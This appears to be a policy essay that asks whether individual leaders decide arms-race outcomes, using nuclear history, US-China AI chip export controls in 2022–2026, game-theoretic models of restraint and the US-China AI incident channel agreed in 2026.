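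Both designs are also limited because the timing of the old leader's departure is random but the choice of successor is not, and more data would not fix this.

### Which leaders want nuclear weapons

Nuclear programmes are a closer match for AI, because a government has to decide whether to pursue a powerful and dangerous technology while watching its rivals. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000. Forty-one of them, in 16 countries, tried to build the bomb. The study's main finding is that former rebels, meaning people who had once tried to overthrow a government, were much more likely to do so. Its model gives a former rebel about a 25 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 4 percent for another leader in the same circumstances. (Both figures are for leaders with no years of restraint behind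 them. Over the whole period, leaders pursued the bomb in only about 3 percent of their years in office.)

Fuhrmann and Horowitz think that people who have fought for power value national independence highly, distrust allies' promises and accept more risk. Dangerous places might also produce both rebel leaders and reasons to want a bomb, so they controlled for civil war, type of government and how the leader took power, and compared leaders of the same country with each other. The link between rebel leaders and pursuing the bomb held. But a country can become more dangerous over time, which could both bring a rebel to power and make the bomb attractive. The United States and Britain are also exceptions, as the only countries on the list that pursued the bomb without ever having a former rebel in charge.

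Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), looks at leaders' beliefs instead of their biographies. He starts from the fact that dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons, but fewer than ten have. This is hard to explain by rivalry alone, as Waltz would. In the 1960s, American officials and others forecast 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s. Hymans argues that most leaders never wanted the bomb, and that those who did were "oppositional nationalists", who saw their nation as naturally opposed to an enemy and at least its equal. In his account, this combination of fear and pride made the bomb feel necessary.

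His cases are France, Australia, Argentina and India. In a commentary published by Smith College, he wrote that Argentina's military rulers never saw their rivalry with Brazil as a "death match", so a nuclear bomb seemed absurd to them. India's Atal Behari Vajpayee, by contrast, was an oppositional nationalist, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the year he took office.

Etel Solingen explains many of the same choices by domestic politics. Leaders whose supporters want foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would put both at risk, while inward-looking leaders have less to lose. If this is right, replacing the leader would change little unless the leader's supporters changed too. Potter and Mukhatzhanova (2008), in *Divining Nuclear Intentions*, praised both Hymans and Solingen but thought they tended to overinterpret their evidence. This is a particular danger when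 explaining choices by leaders' beliefs, because a historian who already knows who built the bomb can usually find a quotation that supports the explanation.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb, 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicist Edward Teller then pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, with the support of the military chiefs and leading members of Congress. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed it, and the commissioners voted three to two against it. On 31 January 1950 Harry Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and approved the work.

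Truman had enough expert support to refuse, but most people who might have been president would probably have agreed too. Thomas Dewey, whom he had beaten in 1948, would have faced the same Soviet bomb, and his fellow Republicans were accusing the Democrats of weakness towards communism. Henry Wallace, the most likely to choose differently, might have refused. He wanted a more conciliatory policy towards Moscow, and he was vice president until January 1945, three months before Roosevelt died. But the process of choosing a president had already excluded him, because party leaders thought him too left-wing and replaced him with Truman on the 1944 ticket.

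It is also unclear how much a refusal would have changed. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could still have waited safely, because at worst it would have had its own hydrogen bomb soon after the Soviet Union did.

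### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969

In 1969 the United States had an arsenal of biological weapons, including anthrax. Congress had been criticising the army's chemical and biological programmes, especially after thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas testing site in Utah. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew President Richard Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that a nuclear power did not need germ weapons and that developing them would show poorer countries how to make their own. The military chiefs wanted to keep the programme. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the stocks destroyed, without waiting for a Soviet promise to do the same.

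Hubert Humphrey, who lost the popular vote to Nixon by less than one percentage point, had worked for arms control for years and would probably have wanted the same thing. It is less certain that he could have done it. Lyndon Johnson, also a Democrat, had kept the programme throughout his five years in office, and Nixon's record as an anticommunist protected him from being called soft on communism. So many leaders might have made the same choice, but some would have found it easier.

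The choice also required little sacrifice, because Nixon thought the United States didn't need biological weapons. He told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the country, it would reply with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union went on to break the treaty that followed.

### Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik, 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the Reykjavik summit and arrived with an offer to halve long-range nuclear weapons. By the second afternoon he and Ronald Reagan were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons within ten years. Few officials on either side had expected this. The American military chiefs had not approved it, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified when she heard. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

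Walter Mondale, who lost to Reagan in 1984, criticised the missile defence plan and might well have accepted that limit. But he would have been much less likely to propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev, much like the successors in Jones and Olken's first study, came to power after his predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, died of illness in March 1985. An older rival such as Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party head, would probably not have offered so much so soon.

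Reykjavik is therefore good evidence that individuals can change what two governments are willing to discuss, but weaker evidence that they can change what governments do, because neither man had to make his generals and legislators accept abolition. The two men did get a smaller agreement through, a treaty signed in December 1987 that eliminated all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

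### The weapons laboratories

All three decisions were about things that scientists and engineers had already invented or proposed. York thought much of the arms race began with such inventions and proposals. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970) he described technologists and contractors who exaggerated Soviet threats and then offered expensive machines to counter them. Dwight Eisenhower had warned in his farewell address that policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". York later asked him whom he meant, and Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

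*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, traces the development of nuclear missile guidance. The first American long-range missiles typically missed by more than two kilometres, while the MX missile of the 1980s missed by about a hundred metres. An accurate missile can destroy enemy missiles in their silos, which gives both sides a reason to shoot first. No president set greater accuracy as a goal and then saw it through. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT worked on guidance for decades, persuaded sceptics that it was possible, and found officers who wanted it.

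However, MacKenzie did not think the technology developed by itself. Greater accuracy needed money and customers, and for many years the navy cared less about it than the air force did, because the navy's first submarine missiles were meant to hit cities. In his account, engineers and officers whom few voters had heard of made the important choices, and different people in those jobs might have produced a different arsenal.

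Presidents could still cancel projects. York's own book describes a nuclear-powered bomber project that ran for 15 years and cost about $1 billion before John F. Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. But laboratories could change a president's mind. In 1978 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories met Jimmy Carter to argue against a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Carter backed away from it. In the terms used for AI companies, the laboratories had most of the initiative, and presidents had a veto, which they used rarely and often late.

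### From Biden to Trump

The United States has changed presidents once since ChatGPT came out. Comparing Biden and Trump is informative for some policies and nearly useless for others.

| Policy | Biden | Trump's second term |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs | Compulsory from October 2023 | No general duty since January 2025 |
| Federal testing of models | AI Safety Institute, by agreement with companies | Same body, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
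| Review before release | Voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Little emphasis at first, then a voluntary review of up to 30 days from June 2026 |
| Data centres | Order opening federal land to them, January 2025 | New order with faster permits, also using federal land, July 2025 |
| Limits on training | None | None |

Trump revoked Biden's safety order within hours of taking office, before the companies, the laws or the competition from China had changed. Harris had promoted Biden's AI policy as vice president and would almost certainly have kept the order, so this is the clearest case in which it mattered who was president. But there is no sign that the order's reporting rules had slowed anyone down, so revoking it was probably not decisive by itself.

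The return of model review suggests that the choice of leader mattered less, because policy changed under the same president. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Sixteen months later Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, mainly after models had become better at hacking. Harris would probably have reviewed the models too, and might have started sooner because the reporting rules would still have been in force. If so, the 2024 election affected when and how formally the government reviewed new models more than whether it did.

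Most longer comparisons of the two presidents face the selection problem. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, so any comparison of American policy before and after that day is also a comparison of policy before and after a Chinese company nearly caught up. Trump also brought new advisers and a Republican Congress with him. With only one change of president to study, researchers cannot separate the effect of Trump's judgement from that of his advisers and Congress, or from what any Republican would have done.

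It also can't show what a president who wanted to slow AI down could achieve, because neither man tried. Both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and let the companies set the pace of training. A president with Wallace's views might act very differently, but a party would first have to nominate someone who held them.

Jones and Olken's results suggest that leaders matter most in autocracies, but China's AI decisions can't be compared across leaders because Xi has been in power since 2012, more than a decade before DeepSeek existed.

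## Who decided which AI chips China may buy

The United States has changed its rules on selling AI chips to China at least six times since 2022, under two presidents. Outsiders know more about who wanted each change than about almost any other decision in the race, because many officials have leaked and many companies have lobbied.

### Biden's controls

In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. On 7 October it published rules that covered equally powerful chips from any company, as well as machines for making advanced chips. The National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, pushed hardest for the policy. Its head, Jake Sullivan, had said in September that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Biden approved the policy, and Commerce wrote and enforced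 the rules.

Nvidia responded by designing new chips for China, the A800 and H800. The rules covered chips that had both high processing power and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept the processing power. The Commerce Department took a year to close this gap. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, so Nvidia's engineers probably affected the race more that year than most of the officials who wrote the rules.

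In October 2023 the US Commerce Department set a limit on processing power alone for AI chips sold to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was good at running already trained models.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In early April 2025 NPR reported that the Trump administration had set aside a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where seats cost $1 million. But on 9 April the Commerce Department told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. In practice this was a ban, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. It is unclear whether Trump himself made the decision to require a licence.

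The ban lasted three months. China had meanwhile restricted its exports of rare earths, which American factories need for magnets, and Huang kept lobbying. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a bargaining chip in the trade talks, so both Huang's lobbying and China's export restrictions may have contributed to the reversal. In August Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of its revenue from the chip in China and settled for 15.

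Trump considered going further that autumn by allowing China to buy a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Before meeting Xi in South Korea in October, he said they might discuss Blackwell. He dropped the idea, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had all advised against the sale.

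### Permission for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. The H200 is older than Blackwell but has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and far exceeds the limit that Biden's officials had set. Huang had met Trump a few days earlier. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Huang largely convinced both Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on America and stop it from developing alternatives.

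The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials routed the chips through the United States for testing and charged a 25 percent import tariff on them. Commerce published the licensing rule in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

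This is strong evidence that it mattered who was president. Biden's officials had banned much weaker chips. Kamala Harris would probably have kept their limits, even though she would have faced the same China and the same Nvidia.

### Why so few chips arrived

Trump's permission did not get many chips into China. Companies asked the US government for permission to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and it approved 879,868 (Inquisitr, 2026, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*). Of those, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The government granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin,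 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Beijing also restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy. Two weeks after the H20 reversal in July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told the largest ones to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026, customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country.

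By August, Beijing was letting in some H200 chips under its own case-by-case import licences, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. By then, Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market.

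Bessent described the result as a "paucity of orders" while China builds its own chips, and guessed that China was many years behind, according to AsiaOne. Many Chinese companies probably wanted the chips and their government held them back, although Bessent's phrase makes it sound as though buyers lost interest. Exporters would hardly have sought licences for 3.4 million chips if nobody in China wanted them, even if some of the applications were speculative.

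Beijing had reasons to accept slower progress in AI for a while. If Tencent and Alibaba can't buy enough from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chip makers, which can then afford to improve their products. China also had little reason to trust a supplier that Washington had cut off in April 2025 and restored in July. But the policy can set developers back, as when DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips.

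Xi's part in this is unknown. Trump said he had told Xi about the H200 decision in advance and that Xi "responded positively", yet Chinese officials kept most of the chips out. Perhaps Xi was only being polite, or left the matter to agencies that wanted to protect Chinese chip makers.

### Three approvals and no action

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Catalini and Rugaber write in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of them. American officials suspect it of diverting some to China, which it denies. Several departments wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that Americans may not supply without a licence.

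A committee makes that decision. Curi and Caputo (2026) explain in a second *Scoop* that Commerce leads it, State, Defense and Energy have seats, and Treasury advises when appropriate. They found that Commerce had not added any companies to the list in more than a year.

Six officials told Caputo and Curi that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but that Lutnick's Commerce Department did not follow through each time. At the November meeting in the Oval Office, Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump phoned Elon Musk, who favoured them, and then told the group to get it done. Outside the room, Lutnick said he would "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick that day and did not immediately comment on the other claims.

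On 13 November Bessent complained on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

Fear of a trade war is enough to explain what Lutnick did, since China's restrictions on rare earths had already hurt American manufacturers once. Critics suspect that he was protecting Nvidia. Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026) quotes The New York Times as saying that some officials and members of Congress thought his department had become "too cozy" with the company. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reports that the investment bank he used to run held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated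 him. But large banks hold shares in many companies.

### The rule in the week of the Shenzhen meeting

Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of being a Chinese agent. China denies the spying allegations. Three days later, Commerce announced a rule on renting chips remotely. In the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the rare step of describing its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council.

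The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. It also requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most of the H200s that Washington had licensed had to stay outside mainland China, so the rule may affect some of the customers Trump had agreed to supply.

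The Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November, as Trump was leaving for Asia. He told reporters that one of his advisers wanted to be friendly with China and another wanted "a blowup". He said he understood both sides and would "make a decision" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. There he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

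China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures." But Beijing went ahead with the meeting, which produced the agreement on military AI, and its official summary did not mention chip controls, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports.

### Was Trump constrained, or did he want both?

One reading is that officials constrained the president. He approved controls three times in six months, but the department responsible for them did nothing until others wrote a rule on its behalf. This resembles the bargaining that Graham Allison described.

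But the officials who told this story mostly seem to have been on Bessent's side, so they had a reason to blame Lutnick rather than Trump. One of them said that Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind. If that worked, Lutnick was not disobeying the president. Trump could also have dismissed him, or given the job to Treasury in May instead of November.

The other reading is that Trump wanted to use both pressure and friendliness. Lutnick could reassure Beijing while Bessent threatened it, and Trump could decide later how much of each he wanted. His comment about understanding both sides fits this reading, but Huang's resignation explains the timing of the rule better. A threat is most useful before it is carried out, and this rule was already in force when Trump met Xi. China announced no concession in return.

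Most likely, Trump could have restricted these sales at any point in 2026 but did not care enough to do so. Then the scandal made it embarrassing to do nothing. If so, he controlled the policy only when he was paying attention to it, and Lutnick decided by default the rest of the time.

The administration soon united behind Trump. On 20 November Bessent said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. He also thought the existing restrictions were enough (PBS News, 2026, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump assured it that Huang was no risk to national security, and by the end of the month Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

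### Congress steps in

In 2025 Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and AMD tried the same approach in September 2026, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

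This time it was failing. By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill included three export control bills, and Congress expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026):

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by making it possible to check where chips are, which could also help to verify an agreement.
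- The Match Act is aimed at chip-making equipment, including ASML's machines.

Huang's testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December had increased support for the bills in both parties. In a survey quoted in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57 percent of voters supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent opposed them.

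The ban on Blackwell would change little at first, because Trump does not allow those sales anyway and the government could still license the H200 case by case, as Faisal (2026) points out in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. But it would stop Trump from allowing the sales later as part of a bargain with Xi, for example in exchange for limits on training.

### How each view does

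| View | Evidence for | Evidence against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders decide | Trump allowed the H200, which Harris probably would not have done | His three approvals in 2026 had little effect until November, and his permission led to few sales | Strong on permission, weak on results |
| Companies decide | Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules and won back the H20 | Chinese companies could not import the chips they wanted, and Nvidia was losing in Congress | Moderate |
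| Institutions decide | Commerce delayed the controls, other departments wrote the rule, and Congress may remove Trump's discretion | Trump could have overruled his officials at any time | Strong on how and when |
| Rivalry decides | China used rare earths as leverage and promoted its own chips | Biden and Trump faced the same rival but set very different limits | Moderate |

The view that a few leaders control the key decisions is weakest where a sale needed several parties to agree. For an H200 to reach Tencent in Shenzhen, Trump had to allow such sales, Commerce had to license this one, Tencent had to want the chip, and Beijing had to let it in. Any of the four could stop the sale.

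### How far this generalises

Chip exports are unusually easy for a government to control. Chips are physical objects, a few companies design the best ones, and TSMC makes most of them. American law requires a licence, so the government can stop a sale by not issuing one. Chinese customs can also block chips at the border. Even so, Chinese companies rented or smuggled some of the chips they couldn't buy.

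Training is harder for a government to control than chip sales, because it happens inside a company's own data centres and no American law requires a licence for it. If Trump struggled to get his own department to restrict chip sales, he would probably struggle more to limit training.

However, the chip dispute may make presidents look weaker than they usually are. It is well documented largely because officials fought over it, and people rarely leak stories about orders carried out on time. In June 2026 the same Commerce Department took only days to bar foreigners from Anthropic's new models, and there is no sign that Lutnick objected.

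## What the answer means for communication channels

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a regular dialogue about AI and have a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. How much these can achieve depends on what each leader wants and on whether he can get companies and officials at home to keep his promises.

### When talk can stop a race

Suppose that two countries each choose between restraining AI development and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice:

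| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries like mutual restraint best, but each does worst if it holds back alone, so each holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

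A leader who sees a 0.5 chance that the other leader will show restraint will race, because restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. If a conversation between them changes only that estimate, raising it to 0.8, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the leader shows restraint.

However, a conversation between leaders mostly reveals what they intend. Suppose the other leader is 80 percent likely to be sincere but can bind the companies at home only 70 percent of the time. The chance of restraint is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is below two thirds, so racing is the better choice again. The first leader would have to be more than 95 percent sure of the other's sincerity to bring the chance up to two thirds. If the other leader could bind the companies less than two thirds of the time, even complete trust would not be enough. Trump's weak power to stop training therefore gives Xi less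 reason to rely on his word, however honest he is.

Talk is even less useful if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p that restraint is worth, whatever the value of p. Reassurance therefore doesn't change the choice, because even a leader who is certain that the rival will show restraint does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country has a reason to promise restraint and then break the promise.

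Which game the two countries are playing depends partly on what their leaders believe. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies a high value for racing while the other country holds back. A leader who expects the winner to lose control of its own AI would value that outcome much less. Evidence about the danger of losing control could help more than assurances about intentions, because it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But each government might suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

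A channel for incidents can be useful in either game. Even if both governments mean to race, neither wants a war to start because one of them mistook an accident for an attack.

### Why cheap promises can work

The assurance game assumes that leaders know each other's payoffs, but they often don't. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied this problem in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each leader knows their own cost of building but not the other leader's. Nearly all leaders would be happiest if neither country built, but would build if they were sure the other would. A few have such low costs that they build whatever the other does.

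Those few can be enough to cause an arms race. For example, suppose that every cost of building between 0 and 10 is equally likely, that a country gains 0.5 by being the only one to build, and that it loses 12 by being the only one not to. The 5 percent of leaders with costs below 0.5 always build. Any other leader who doesn't build now faces a 5 percent risk of being the only one without the weapons. Building is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.075 before costs, so leaders with costs below 1.075 build too, which raises the share to almost 11 percent. The higher risk makes building worthwhile for leaders with slightly higher costs, and the share climbs to 17, 25 and 34 percent, until a few steps later everyone builds.

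Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is then certain if the leaders can't communicate and fear spreads fast enough. Fear spreads fast enough if, for every possible cost c of building, the share of leaders with costs below c, multiplied by the loss from being the only one not to build, is at least c. In the example, the product is 1.2c, which meets the condition.

In the next version of the model, each leader can send a message before deciding whether to build. Leaders lose nothing by sending one and nobody can check whether it is true, so a leader who plans to build can lie. But if leaders who always build are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. The most aggressive leaders lie by sending the same friendly message as the peaceful ones. Moderately aggressive leaders identify themselves, which breaks the chain of fear in the middle, because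 a leader who receives a friendly message then has to worry only about the rare liar.

The result shows only that talk can work, because there is also an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages and builds. The model also treats each country as one person whose decision takes effect automatically. A president who wants restraint but can't stop the companies looks to Beijing much like one who always builds. If presidents failed to stop the companies 30 percent of the time, as in the assurance game above, such presidents would not be rare.

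### What hotlines have done

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy in translation. The American and Soviet governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. They used a teleprinter link rather than a red telephone because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give the reader time to think.

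The hotline could correct misunderstandings but not remove real conflicts of interest. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages over it. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were not joining the war. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed in the country.

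The hotline also relied on people well below the leaders, including military staff who tested it every hour. Later agreements gave such people more of the work of communicating. The American and Soviet navies began meeting regularly under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. In 1987, both governments agreed to create centres that notify each other of missile launches.

Washington has had less success with Beijing. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused.

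### Why nobody answered

One explanation is that authority in China is too concentrated for lower-level hotlines to work. An officer who answers the phone before the party leadership has decided what to say can offer nothing useful and may ruin his career. If this is right, a hotline between defence ministries will fail in the first hours of a crisis, when it is most needed, and only a call to Xi would be useful.

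Chinese leaders don't always answer calls in a crisis. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two countries had opened a presidential hotline the year before, yet Bill Clinton could not speak to Jiang Zemin for about a week. Jiang was less dominant than Xi is now, so he may have needed to agree on a response with his colleagues first.

Beijing may also have stayed silent on purpose. In 2023 its defence ministry blamed the United States for failing to create the right atmosphere for a call. Chinese officials have long objected to American surveillance flights near their coast, and a reliable crisis line would make those flights less risky for the United States. If Beijing is using silence as a form of pressure, calling someone more senior will not end it.

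A more hopeful view is that lower-level channels work once leaders have approved them and officials have practised using them. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and the following September the American commander in the Pacific held a video call with his Chinese counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. That seems right, but a routine call is a much easier test than a call after a collision, and nobody yet knows whether the Chinese commander would answer then.

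### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials had discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, before Trump and Xi agreed on their own dialogue. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the second round of the Geneva talks never took place after Trump returned to office. This is some evidence for the leader-centred view, since a new president was enough to end a dialogue between governments, even if only through neglect.

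Trump then revived it. He visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and said on the way home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Explaining the American aims, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University points out that this shifted attention from military rivalry between the two states to a threat they share. It was a sensible place to start, because neither government gains if a criminal gang attacks the financial system, but two countries can cooperate fully against criminals and still race each other.

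Bessent also said that being ahead allowed the United States to discuss AI with China. A trailing country might hear this as an attempt to lock in the rules while it is still behind, which would make it harder to reassure.

### The proposal in Manhattan

On 20 September Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent called the proposal a means of communication, not a treaty. Greer said that controls on chip exports were not up for discussion, although they were the issue Beijing had most wanted to reopen. The Chinese side did not initially say whether it accepted Bessent's proposal.

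Two days earlier, CNN had reported a near miss. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), American intelligence analysts had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was taking nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

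Huxiu suggests that this incident led to the alert channel, but neither government has made that connection, and Bessent had been talking about a protocol since May. A hotline would not have caught the error, because the Americans believed the report. It could have helped after a boarding, when Washington would have needed to persuade Beijing quickly that the boarding was a mistake.

Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, could negotiate the channel but not approve it. Sources said on 21 September that Trump would decide whether to go ahead, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). Trump therefore had a veto over a plan that Bessent had put to the Chinese. He may also have initiated the new dialogue, since Bessent later said that it had begun on Trump's instructions, according to Sputnik, a Russian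 state news agency. But officials tend to give presidents credit for such things, and Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails in September.

### What the two governments agreed

Xi's visit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and Beijing confirmed both the next day. The two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said both leaders agreed on the new name. The next session was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

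ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the outlet that such working-level mechanisms could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone could.

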